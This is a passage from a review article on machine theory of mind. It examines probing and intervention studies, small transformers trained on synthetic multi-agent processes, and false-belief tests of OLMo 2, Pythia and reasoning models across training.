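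Later experiments answered some of these objections. In large enough models, probes trained on one set of true and false statements also worked on different sets. Researchers then changed activations along the directions they had found, which made models treat false statements as true and vice versa.

Herrmann and Levinstein went on to propose four criteria for deciding whether an internal state is a belief:

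- Accuracy: it should usually be right about things the network has had the chance to learn.
- Coherence: it should respect logical relations, for instance by giving a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one.
- Uniformity: it should have the same format for different subjects, such as geography and chemistry.
- Use: the network should rely on it when it answers or acts.

A network can meet each of these criteria to a greater or lesser degree. The transfer between sets of statements is evidence of uniformity, and the interventions are evidence of use. Neither rules out that the direction represents what most people would say, because most people are usually right about simple factual statements. To distinguish truth from common opinion, researchers need statements on which the evidence available to the network contradicts what most people would say.

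A network's representation of Anna's beliefs could also meet the criteria. It could be coherent and uniform, the network would use it to predict what she does, and it could be accurate if Anna is well informed. To show that a belief is the network's own, researchers have to show that the network uses it to answer questions about the world when nobody has asked about Anna.

### Does a network represent its own beliefs as it represents other people's?

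A network could represent that a ball is in a bag without representing that this is only its own view, which might be out of date. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) tested whether language models can take their own ignorance into account.

He had them play a text-based game with one teammate and two opponents. Players enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers, and they don't know what happens there while they are outside. At the end, one player has to name the object in a certain container and earns a point for the right answer. Before that, the model can pass without losing points, or give up half a point to tell or ask another player what is in a container.

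Suppose the teammate puts an apple in a bag and leaves, and someone then replaces the apple with a ball. If the teammate has to answer, the model should mention the ball. If the teammate saw the change, the model should pass. In the matching test of self-knowledge, the model has to answer. It should ask the teammate if the model left the room while others were still inside, and pass if the model saw the final placement. A model that always chose the same action would score 50%.

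Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. Without writing out their reasoning, the most recent ones did as well as human players at judging what others knew, but no model did notably better than chance at judging what it knew itself. When they could write out their reasoning, some reached human level on both.

Two further experiments help to locate the problem. In one, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew. In the other, he kept the story but asked one-word questions about who knew what. He ran both without written reasoning, on models that had at least partly succeeded in the original game:

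| Whose knowledge | Original game | Knowledge listed | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 53% | 92% | 62% |
| The teammate's | 89% | 98% | 95% |

The models could therefore usually choose the right action once they had the relevant facts, but they had trouble working out from the story that they might be ignorant. When asked directly what a teammate with a false belief thought was in the container, they were right 99.7% of the time.

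Models seem to track other players' knowledge to some extent. Adding irrelevant events to the story had little consistent effect on models that answered without written reasoning, but adding more changes in what the players knew or believed made these models less accurate about the teammate.

The contrast between self and others may be partly due to how the game presents them. The story describes the change that a teammate missed, but it can't describe what happened while the model itself was away, so the model has to infer from its absence that something *could* have changed. A fairer comparison would have the model and its teammate leave together while an opponent stays behind, and then ask whether each of them can be sure what is in the bag. If models did equally badly on both questions, their difficulty would be with reasoning about unseen events rather than about themselves.

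Ackerman studied only what models do, so his results don't show whether they use the same internal format for their own beliefs and other people's. The value slot that Steele and colleagues found served for both Anna's belief and reality, but "reality" was again only what the narrator stated. An experimenter could instead use a fact the model learned in training, such as hydrogen's atomic number. They would train a subspace so that exchanging its contents changes the model's answers about what James believes the number is, then make the same exchange while the model answers the plain question without a story. If the plain answer changed from 1 to 3, it would share a format for its content with James's belief. To find out whether the model also represents the belief as its own, the experimenter would need to ask what the model itself thinks, and look for a router that affects this answer but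 not the answers about James or hydrogen.

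## What small networks learn when trained from scratch

Language models learn from text full of remarks about what people think. When researchers find that a model represents Anna's belief separately from reality, they can't tell which part of the training data led to this, or whether a network could learn it just by predicting what people do. These questions are easier to answer with small networks trained on artificial data. Because researchers write the program that generates the data, they can calculate what an ideal predictor would keep track of and compare that with the network's activations. They can also repeat the training with different starting weights to check that a result isn't a fluke.

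### Estimating a hidden state

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states with fixed probabilities and output a token at each move. One example in the paper is a machine that outputs a 0, a 1 and a random digit, over and over.

Someone who sees only the digits has to estimate where in the cycle the machine is. Suppose the first digit is 0. It could be the fixed 0 or the random digit, and the fixed 0 is twice as likely. The next digit is therefore the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If it is 1, the first digit must have been the fixed 0, and the digit after the 1 will be the random one.

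In general, let η be a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state. Let M⁽ˣ⁾ be a table of the probabilities that the machine outputs token x while moving from one state to another. After seeing x, the ideal observer changes η to:

η′ = ηM⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηM⁽ˣ⁾)

Shai and colleagues call η a "belief state". It is the observer's own estimate of what the machine is doing, not a belief attributed to the machine.

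Different estimates can lead to the same prediction for the next token. After "01", the next digit is random, and after "10", it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, so in both cases it is 0 half the time. But the digit after next is always 0 following "01" and is 0 only a quarter of the time following "10".

In the main experiment, the machine had three hidden states. An ideal observer's estimate of the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points the observer can reach form a fractal. After training, a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional residual stream to a plane reproduced this fractal. The match improved gradually during training, and it held when the researchers fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the estimates among the sequences, the fitted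 map sent every activation to the middle of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce fractals from arbitrary data.

In a second process, many different estimates led to the same next-token prediction. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between the estimates (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but not those between the next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). Learning to predict one token at a time had thus led the network to keep information it would need only for later predictions. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that attention heads approximate the update in parallel instead of one token at a time.

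### Two agents that respond to each other

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this work to two machines that respond to each other, which they call agents. In each round, agent T receives U's latest symbol x, outputs a symbol y and updates its hidden state. Agent U then receives y, outputs the next x and updates its own hidden state. In the main experiment, T had three hidden states and U had two.

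A transformer with four layers and 120 dimensions learned to predict sequences of eight pairs (x, y). Each of the six possible pairs was a single token, so the input didn't indicate that there were two agents or which part of a pair came from which agent.

By step 50,000 of training, linear probes on the final layer recovered the ideal estimates of both agents' hidden states with an R² of at least 0.992. But a high R² is not strong evidence on its own. When Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the agents' roles, probes reached at least 0.83 before training, probably because the sequences are so short that little computation is left for the probe. Training raised the figure to at least 0.998.

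Their intervention is better evidence. They first described each activation h as a constant plus a contribution from each estimate:

h ≈ c + E_T b_T + E_U b_U

Here b_T and b_U are the ideal estimates for the two agents, and the matrices E_T and E_U are fitted to the data. To change only the estimate of T, the researchers took b_T′ from another sequence and added E_T(b_T′ − b_T) to the activation. They compared the network's prediction with that of an ideal predictor that had the new estimate of T and the old estimate of U. This edit and the corresponding one for U each closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and its target. Partial edits produced intermediate predictions, which suggests that the network had not just memorised particular cases.

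Fitting this formula was crucial because reversing the probes was not a reliable way to make edits. Ehrlich and colleagues report that the probes sometimes found weak directions that matched an estimate but had little effect on the output.

The two subspaces are separate enough that an experimenter can change one estimate without changing the other, but they are not perpendicular. Across all the experiments, between 13% and 58% of one agent's subspace lay within its partners' subspaces.

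### Why separate estimates take up less space

Let |R| and |S| be the numbers of hidden states of T and U, and |X| the number of symbols U can output. At the start of a round, U has already chosen its next symbol, but the observer hasn't seen it yet. A joint code therefore needs a probability for every combination of T's state, U's state and U's symbol. The last probability follows from the others, because they add up to one, so the number of dimensions is:

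|S||R||X| − 1

A code with a separate estimate for each agent needs only:

(|R| − 1) + (|S||X| − 1) = |R| + |S||X| − 2

If each set has three members, the joint code needs 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 dimensions, and the separate code needs 3 + 9 − 2 = 10.

The smaller code loses no information as long as the two estimates are independent. If T has a 70% chance of being in its first state, and U has a 20% chance of having a certain state and symbol, the chance of both is 14%. The network can calculate this when needed instead of storing it. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that estimates that start out independent stay independent. T's behavior depends only on its own state and on symbols the observer sees, so once the observer has seen those symbols, knowing U's state would reveal nothing more about T's state.

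The savings grow quickly with the number of agents. The last three rows of the table are for a game of telephone, in which each agent has three hidden states and three symbols and passes its output to the next agent.

| Setting | Joint code | Separate code |
|---|---|---|
| Three members in each set | 26 | 10 |
| Main experiment with T and U | 11 | 5 |
| Telephone, two agents | 80 | 16 |
| Telephone, three agents | 728 | 24 |
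| Telephone, five agents | 59,048 | 40 |

This pushes training toward representing the agents separately. A network with 120 dimensions can't fit a full joint code for three or more agents, but it can easily fit separate estimates. Transformers trained on the telephone game with three to five agents used separate estimates. The number of dimensions that captured 95% of the variation in their residual stream was within one of the number for ideal separate estimates. For ideal joint estimates, that number would have been 19 with three agents and 124 with five.

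The network had plenty of room for the 11 dimensions a joint estimate needs, so lack of space can't explain why it separated T and U. It may have done so partly because the calculations are simpler. For each pair of symbols, updating a joint estimate takes a 12 × 12 table, while updating separate estimates takes one 3 × 3 table and one 4 × 4 table. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) also found that transformers tend to learn separate codes even when they have room for a joint one. When the parts of a process weren't independent, transformers still learned separate estimates first, even though these lost information, and added the missing dimensions later.

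### Where the separation breaks down

Two of the pairs that Ehrlich and colleagues tested included a machine of a different type and were hard to steer. In one pair, the edits closed 74% of the gap for one agent and 90% for the other. In the other pair, they closed 69% for one agent, but editing the estimate of its partner moved the prediction further from the target. The researchers don't know why. The overlap between the subspaces doesn't explain it, because other pairs with similar overlap were easy to steer.

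Separation can also fail when the network receives only part of the exchange. Suppose Anna's last message and Ben's hidden state are each 0 or 1, Ben replies "yes" only when they match, and the network receives only his replies. After a "yes", the network should represent the message and the state as equal, although it can't determine whether both are 0 or both are 1. Separate estimates of the message and the state would each give 0 and 1 a 50% probability, losing the fact that the two match.

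Ehrlich and colleagues tested this with agents that had five hidden states and three symbols each. When an ideal observer saw both agents' outputs, eight dimensions captured 95% of the variation in its estimates. When one agent's outputs were hidden, about 22 dimensions were needed. The average for trained transformers also rose, from 16 dimensions to 27 or 28. The number increased in all ten comparisons, though by only two in one case, and there was no consistent difference in the number of dimensions needed to capture 80% of the variation.

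Stories often leave out some of what people say and do, so a language model may lose information if it keeps its estimates of two characters entirely separate.

### Hidden states are not beliefs

The subspaces for T and U contain the network's estimates of each agent's hidden state, not of the agent's beliefs about the world. In these experiments, a hidden state is only a setting that affects what the agent does next. The estimate "T is probably in state 2" is like "Anna is probably tired", not like "Anna thinks the cup is blue". T's state isn't about anything, so it can't be true or false, and nothing in the experiment corresponds to a false belief.

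*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) argues that a network trained to predict records of poker games has to estimate which cards the players hold. Estimating that Ben has an ace is different from estimating that Anna *thinks* he has one, because only the second estimate is about a player's belief. *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formally defines the second kind of estimate as a probability distribution over other agents' beliefs.

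Separate subspaces also don't show that the network has a concept of an agent. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that two agents responding to each other could have produced any sequence of pairs. A network might separate rainfall from the level of a river in the same way, if doing so made them easier to predict.

To represent that Anna has a false belief, a network would also have to bind the content of that belief to her and track what has changed since she last looked. Other experiments show how networks learn to do both.

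### Learning to bind variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on short programs. A simplified example is "a = 1, b = a, d = 2, c = b", followed by a query for c. The answer is 1, because c refers to b, which refers to a. The real programs had 16 assignments and a query, with chains of up to four steps and other chains as distractors. The network had 38 million parameters and had never seen ordinary language or code. It learned in three phases:

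| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | About 12% | The answer is a digit. |
| 1,200–14,000 | About 56% | The answer is often the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. |
| 34,000–105,400 | Over 99% | The answer is at the end of the chain that starts at the queried variable. |

The shortcut in the second phase works fairly well because long chains often lead back to the first line. Five more runs with different random seeds went through the same phases.

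Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions to find out how the trained network follows a chain. They replaced activations with those from a program whose chain ended in a different number. This showed that the number moves from one assignment in the chain to the next, mostly in layers 6 to 9. They also found one subspace for numbers and another for variable names. Exchanging only these subspaces had the predicted effect in 92% and 87% of cases, respectively.

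The network doesn't seem to keep a complete list of variables and values in one place. The best linear probe recovered the full list at the end of a line only 9% of the time. The network has to link the assignments before the input shows which variable matters, like a model that processes a story before the question comes.

Wu and colleagues also tested recombination by training a new network with 10% of the combinations of variables and numbers withheld. It handled the withheld combinations about as well as the rest. The original network followed chains of up to 13 steps, provided the answer wasn't on the first two lines. This is surprising because the network has 12 layers, and following one link per layer would allow at most 12 steps. It may combine several links at once.

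When the answer was on the first line, the network usually still used the first-line shortcut, sending that number straight to the end of the program in an early layer. This worked for programs of the usual length, but accuracy on first-line answers fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. A network can therefore learn a general method and still rely on an earlier shortcut in cases where it normally works.

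Whether a network learns to bind depends on the training data. In early experiments with fewer distractors or shorter chains, networks learned shortcuts that made binding unnecessary. Wu and colleagues had to design the programs so that these shortcuts failed.

The paper describes the result as binding "without explicit architectural support". The network had no built-in variables or roles, but it did have built-in attention, so the experiment doesn't show that a network could learn to bind without attention. Variables also differ from beliefs because each variable has only one value, whereas two people can believe different things about the same fact. A program in which a = 1 for Anna and a = 2 for Ben would be a closer analogy.

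### Learning to track changes

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers on a task like a shell game. The network reads a sequence of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and predicts their order after each one. If it updated the order one rearrangement at a time and each update took a layer, it would soon run out of layers.

Instead, the networks seemed to combine neighbouring rearrangements. Two successive rearrangements are equivalent to a single one, so one layer can combine pairs, the next can combine pairs of pairs, and so on. Seven layers can combine up to 2⁷ = 128 rearrangements this way.

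Some networks first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, a shortcut that narrows the six possible orders of three objects to three. They then identified the correct order by combining rearrangements. Networks without the shortcut tended to learn faster and handle longer sequences better.

Two networks with the same design could learn different methods just because they saw the training examples in a different order. Earlier training also affected the method, since transformers that first learned to predict whether the number of swaps was odd or even went on to use the shortcut. Networks with similar scores on a false-belief task may therefore be using different methods.

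The task has only one reality and no observers. If Anna left after the tenth rearrangement, a network representing her belief would have to retrieve the order as it was then, link it to her, and keep it separate from the current order. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use either method for situations described in ordinary language.

### An experiment with false beliefs

*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) comes closer to false beliefs. It describes ToMnet, a network that learned to predict the actions of simulated agents with a limited field of view. If objects changed places where an agent couldn't see them, the agent kept its old beliefs about where they were, and ToMnet learned that agents can act on such false beliefs. An extended version also predicted the agents' beliefs, but it was trained partly on the agents' own reports of them. Its success therefore doesn't show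 whether learning to predict actions alone would have led it to represent beliefs.

Researchers could apply Ehrlich and colleagues' method to agents whose hidden states are estimates of something. Suppose a ball moves between three boxes, and two simple programs, Anna and Ben, each see only some of the moves. Each program acts on its own estimate of where the ball is. A transformer reads a record of the ball's moves, who was watching, and which boxes Anna and Ben opened, and is trained only to predict the next event.

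The researchers would know at every moment where the ball is, where Anna thinks it is and where Ben thinks it is. They could look for a separate subspace for each of these and then replace the contents of Anna's. If the network represents her belief there, the network should change its prediction about her but not about Ben or the ball.

If Anna always opened the box where she thought the ball was, the subspace might represent only her next action. She should therefore want to find the ball in some cases and avoid it in others. The same change of belief should then make the network predict that she will open a box in the first kind of case and stay away from it in the second.

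The researchers should also run a version that leaves the ball's moves out of the record. Because Anna and Ben watch the same ball, evidence about what one of them thinks would then also be evidence about what the other thinks. Separate estimates would lose information, as they did when one agent's outputs were hidden, so the network might learn a joint code instead.

Finally, the researchers could test recombination by leaving some cases out of training, such as all those where Ben is wrong about the third box, and checking whether the exchanges still work in them.

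## When false-belief answers appear in language-model training

Researchers who train a network on artificial data can calculate what the network needs to track. They can't do this for a language model trained on trillions of words, but some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can give each copy the same stories to see when correct answers about beliefs appear and what appears before them.

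### Twelve scenarios in 192 versions

The main studies all use stories from Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* In one of them, David puts some wine in the garage and gets a drink from the fridge. Marta later moves the wine to the fridge. The story has 16 versions, because four things vary independently:

- David watches Marta move the wine (true belief), or he is out at the time (false belief).
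- The last sentence is "David thinks the wine is in the" (explicit cue) or "David goes to get the wine from the" (implicit cue).
- The story mentions either the garage or the fridge first.
- The story mentions either the garage or the fridge last.

Twelve such scenarios make 192 texts. A model that always names either the last location mentioned or the garage will be right half the time.

The model doesn't have to write an answer. Researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to the two locations as the next word:

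log-odds = log₂(p(garage) / p(fridge))

If the model gives "garage" a probability of 20% and "fridge" 5%, the base-2 log-odds are 2. A positive value is correct if David was out, and a negative one if he was watching. Of the 613 people who each completed one text, 82.7% answered correctly.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the public training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two families of open models, and found no copies of these stories. The models may still have learned the plot from other false-belief stories, which follow much the same pattern.

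### What size and text explain

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues tested 41 fully trained models from five families. Only 14 gave answers that depended reliably on whether the character had seen the object being moved. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models, all 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, reached 74.5%. Accuracy was about eight percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters. The amount of training text made no clear difference after controlling for model size, but the analysis did not test whether large models benefit more from additional text than small ones.

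The researchers also tested how well the models' probabilities predicted people's answers. The best model accounted for 26% of the variation in human answers across texts. Adding whether the character had seen the move improved the prediction for every model, so people were responding to the character's knowledge in a way that the models' probabilities did not capture. The character's knowledge also changed people's answers more than any model's.

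Trott, Taylor and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language can account for some human sensitivity to beliefs but, judging by these models, not all of it. What explains the rest is an open question, and they mention experience of the physical world, social interaction and innate constraints as possibilities.

A different model might extract more from the same text, so the gap does not show that text lacks the necessary information. Size alone is unlikely to close the gap, since the best of seven additional models, most with about 70 billion parameters, scored 73.4%. But the sample excludes the leading closed models, whose developers don't disclose how they train them.

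### When the answers improve

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) compared training checkpoints from two model families. The Pythia models have 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on about 300 billion tokens. The three OLMo 2 models have 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and were trained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens.

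Every Pythia model and the smallest OLMo 2 model stayed at chance throughout training. Only the two larger OLMo 2 models improved, and only late in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Answering false-belief questions above chance therefore seems to require both a large model and a lot of text. The need for a large model is consistent with the difficulty Steele and colleagues had with 3-billion-parameter models. The evidence on the amount of text is less clear, because the two families also differ in their training text and methods.

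Kouwenhoven and colleagues date the change earlier. They report that OLMo 2 first did better than chance on the belief stories after 12.5% of its training text, but reached 80% on a broad test of grammar after only 0.05%. They describe this as taking 25 times as long, although the ratio of their percentages is 250. In their appendix, they give 25 billion tokens for grammar and at least 300 billion for beliefs, a factor of at least 12. Grammar comes well before beliefs in all these figures. Pythia's training ended at about 300 billion tokens, which would help explain why it never improved.

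The two dates may be closer than they appear. Rivière and colleagues chose checkpoints at ever-longer intervals, so few come from the later part of training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used 50 evenly spaced checkpoints for each model and found that performance on the belief stories fluctuated a lot from one to the next. Performance also differs so much between the four conditions that a model can score above chance overall while failing nearly all the texts of one kind.

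### Facts before beliefs

To represent what David believes, a model should first be able to track what happened to the wine. Rivière and colleagues tested this by adding a different last sentence to each story. In a story about a shovel, for example, the model had to complete sentences about where the shovel was at the start and at the end, who had "put" it in its original location, and who had "moved" it to the new one.

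In the largest OLMo 2 model tested, answers about where the object was at the start and end generally improved earlier than answers about beliefs, and ended up more accurate. This order would be expected if the model used its record of events to work out who believes what, but also if questions about locations were simply easier, so the order alone doesn't show that one ability depends on the other.

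The model also did well at naming the person who moved the object, but badly at naming the person who first put it down. Throughout training, it preferred the mover for both questions. The preference remained when Rivière and colleagues used "put" in both questions, so the difference in wording did not explain it. A model that always names the mover would answer the question about moving correctly, so the good score on that question is weak evidence that the model kept track of who did what.

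Marta's beliefs provide a stricter test. She moves the wine to the fridge herself, so she knows it is there whether or not David was watching. But when the text ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model favoured the garage, and gave it a higher probability when David had missed the move. The wording affected the log-odds more than twice as much as David's knowledge did.

Ullman found the same error in GPT-3.5 when he asked about the person who had moved the cat. This error is a failure of binding, because the model should link the outdated location only to David. Questions about David alone would not have revealed it.

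Models with better overall scores can still have difficulty with simple facts. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024), which presents a program for generating difficult stories, reports that models failed some questions that did not require them to distinguish one person's view from another's, because everyone in the story would have given the same answer.

### Why the two studies disagree about true beliefs

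Rivière and colleagues report that all their models did better on true beliefs than on false ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who tested 17 models from six families, found that larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. The two findings seem to conflict even for the same model, OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters:

| Accuracy of OLMo 2 13B | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, action | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, action |
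|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over pretraining (Rivière and colleagues) | 68% | 30% | 50% | 78% |
| End of pretraining (Kouwenhoven and colleagues) | 94% | 54% | 19% | 90% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of checkpoints. The first row is an average that includes many early checkpoints, at which the model could hardly do the task. The second row describes the fully pretrained model. Rivière and colleagues' own curves show the change between the two towards the end of pretraining, when accuracy suddenly fell on true-belief texts with "thinks" and suddenly rose on false-belief texts with an action.

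The drop is surprising because the true-belief texts should be easy. David has seen everything, so the model could answer correctly by saying where the wine is. At the end of pretraining, it answered only 19% of these cases correctly, far below chance.

### What "thinks" does to the answers

Kouwenhoven and colleagues report the accuracy of four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining. The last two columns below, calculated from their figures, show how much more often each model named the original location when the character had missed the move than when he had seen it. A model whose answers didn't depend on what the character saw would have a gap of zero, whichever location it named more often.

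| Parameters | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, action | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, action | Gap, "thinks" | Gap, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 25% | 75% | 77% | 4 points | 2 points |
| 7 billion | 56% | 4% | 69% | 100% | 25 points | 4 points |
| 13 billion | 94% | 54% | 19% | 90% | 13 points | 44 points |
| 32 billion | 98% | 83% | 35% | 75% | 33 points | 58 points |

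The highest scores on false beliefs are misleading. When the text used "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model named the original location in 94% of the false-belief texts but also in 81% of the true-belief ones, a gap of 13 points. When the text described an action instead, the model was right about false beliefs much less often, but its answers depended much more on what the character had seen. People's overall accuracy of 82.7% corresponds to an average gap of about 65 points. The gap can underestimate a model's sensitivity to what the character has seen when the model names one location almost every time, because a small change in its probabilities then rarely changes the answer.

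The larger models had therefore learned something about who knows what, and had also learned to favour the original location after "thinks". The pattern was similar across all 17 models, with "thinks" improving answers about false beliefs and worsening answers about true ones.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute this pattern to "thinks", but the other ending, "David goes to get the wine from the", may itself favour the fridge, because people can only get wine from a place where there is wine. The 7-billion-parameter model named the new location in 98% of the texts with this ending. To measure the two effects separately, researchers would need a third ending that favours neither location.

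### A shortcut or a lesson from usage?

The preference for the original location after "thinks" may arise because "thinks" hints that the person is wrong. Linguists call this hint an anti-presupposition. It arises because a speaker who agreed with the person would normally say "knows".

If "thinks" often appears in training text when someone is wrong, a model that predicts text well should learn to associate the word with false beliefs. It can't do this by simply linking "thinks" to one location, because the locations and their order vary. The model has to represent where the wine really is, or at least which location is out of date, before it can favour the outdated location.

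Human answers support this reading. Trott, Taylor and colleagues found that "thinks" multiplied the odds of naming the original location by about 2.8 for people and about 2.9 for the median model. The character's knowledge, however, had a larger effect on people than on any model.

However, the median includes many small models that can barely do the task. "Thinks" had a stronger effect in larger models, so the models that are best at the task tend to depend on this hint more than small ones typically do.

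A hint should also give way to better evidence. When a story says that David watched Marta move the wine, there is no reason to suppose that he is wrong about where it is, and still less reason to suppose that she is. The link between "thinks" and being wrong is reasonable to learn from usage, but OLMo 2 13B used it as a shortcut in cases where the story had ruled out a mistake.

This account is incomplete because neither group counted how often "thinks" introduces a false statement in the training text. Trott, Taylor and colleagues say only that a model could learn the link if this happens often. Researchers could do the count in OLMo 2's training data, which are public. They could also replace "thinks" with "knows" in the true-belief stories. If the models have learned the contrast between the two words, their preference for the original location should then disappear.

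### Steering with a "think" direction

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also looked for the effect of "thinks" inside the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B. They made a steering vector by averaging the difference in last-token activations between the "thinks" and action versions of the same text. They built it from 11 scenarios and tested it on the twelfth, so it couldn't contain information about the locations in the test story.

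Steering worked best in layers 10 to 12, with these effects on accuracy:

| Text | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, action | Higher | Lower |
| False belief, "thinks" | Lower | Lower |
| True belief, action | Lower | Higher |
| True belief, "thinks" | Little change | Higher |

Most of these results are consistent with the vector pushing the model towards the original location. The exception is the false-belief text with "thinks", where adding the vector lowered accuracy instead of leaving it unchanged. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that doubling an existing signal may disrupt the model.

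Their claim that the vector is the cause of the models' behaviour on these stories is broader than the experiment supports. Besides using different verbs, one ending describes a state and ends in "in the", while the other describes an action and ends in "from the", and the vector includes all these differences. The vector also may not represent believing, because a signal to name a location other than the real one would have the same effect. Such a signal would resemble the router that Steele and colleagues found, but nobody has compared the two.

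A vector for believing should have a similar effect if researchers derive it from other verbs, such as "believes" or "assumes", and it should leave answers about the wine's real location unchanged. Kouwenhoven and colleagues list both tests as future work.

### What further training changes

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to be a useful assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers, and in direct preference optimisation, it learns to favour answers that people or other models have rated more highly. One hypothesis is that this training improves the model's reasoning about beliefs, because a helpful assistant has to consider the user's perspective.

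The evidence on instruction tuning is mixed. Across their 17 models, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that instruction-tuned versions were more accurate overall, mainly because they did better on false beliefs with an action. In OLMo 2, both kinds of training helped somewhat with false beliefs, especially in the smaller models. They did little to correct the error on true beliefs, and the 32-billion-parameter model became clearly worse at them. Rivière and colleagues also found that OLMo 2 13B improved markedly on false beliefs with an action, but its answers after "thinks" hardly changed.

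Trott, Taylor and colleagues found that tuned models were only slightly more accurate when asked a question (62% on average) than when completing a sentence (59.4%). But the answer to each question still began with "David thinks the wine is in the", so the hint remained.

Reasoning models get further training to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers reward them for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' study, reasoning versions were even more sensitive to the wording than the models they were based on. They did worse on false beliefs when the text ended with an action, and worse on true beliefs too. The researchers tested only two model families and measured the probability of the next word, so the result shows how the training changed the models' immediate answers, not how well they answer after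 reasoning.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, did let the models reason. They wrote new versions of Ullman's altered stories, so that models could not have memorised the published ones. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, and writes a label on it himself that reads "nike shoes". Asked what he believes is inside, Claude without reasoning answered that he believes it contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself. They gave half marks in such cases.

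Every model failed two of the seven alterations, although GPT-5 got half marks on one of them. On the other five, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 70% without. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but does not give them a new ability. The self-correction about Jake's box fits this view, but the comparison involved only ten questions, and it tested Claude without reasoning, not Claude before it was trained to reason.

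The two failures involved objects in plain sight. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. When Adu returns, he should be able to see the flower on the suitcase. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" in its reasoning and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models can't picture the scene. Another explanation, that Claude recognised the plot and gave the usual answer, fits its reasoning at least as well.

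Older results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce, from a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, show that reasoning can also make this habit stronger. They come from a reworded version of ToMi, a set of stories about moved objects. "Effort" is a setting for how long the model reasons:

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning) | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
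| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, medium effort | 96.0% | 45.5% | 70.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini's accuracy on false beliefs rose by almost exactly as much as its accuracy on true beliefs fell. Someone who saw only the false-belief scores would conclude that reasoning had nearly solved the task. More effort did improve o1's performance, raising its accuracy on true beliefs while its accuracy on false beliefs stayed about the same. These OpenAI models are no longer current, but newer ones would need the same comparison.

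*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that small models rewarded for correct answers about beliefs, through reinforcement learning, don't acquire an ability that carries over to other tests.

### Changing the training text

Researchers can use checkpoints to see when an ability appears, but to find out which part of the training text produced it, they would have to change the text. Trott, Jones and colleagues list three candidates from research on children: verbs for mental states, conversational exchanges, and certain grammatical constructions. They suggest comparing models trained on different kinds of text, such as mostly dialogue. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) discusses a proposal to train models on text with and without words like "know" and "believe". Kouwenhoven and colleagues would like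 to see a model trained on text without the standard false-belief plot.

Searches of preprints up to October 2026 turned up no study that did any of this. The closest is *Explore Theory of Mind*, which changed the text used for additional training after pretraining. Scores on ToMi improved only when this text contained a large share of questions on which the characters' beliefs differ. Ordinary text, such as news articles, probably contains few situations that require a reader to keep track of differing beliefs, which could be one reason models need so much of it. But the additional training used stories and questions like those in the test, so the results don't show what a model would learn from ordinary text.

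An experiment on mental verbs would need at least three models of the same size, one trained on the full text, one on text without sentences that contain words like "thinks" and "believes", and one on text with the same number of other sentences removed. If only the second model showed no preference for the original location after an explicit cue, this would confirm that the preference comes from how mental verbs are used. The test on actions would be more important. If the second model still predicted that David will go to the garage when he missed the move and to the fridge when he saw it, then a model can learn to use what people have seen without training on sentences about what they think. The explicit cue would be a poor test for this model, since it would have had almost no training on the word "thinks".

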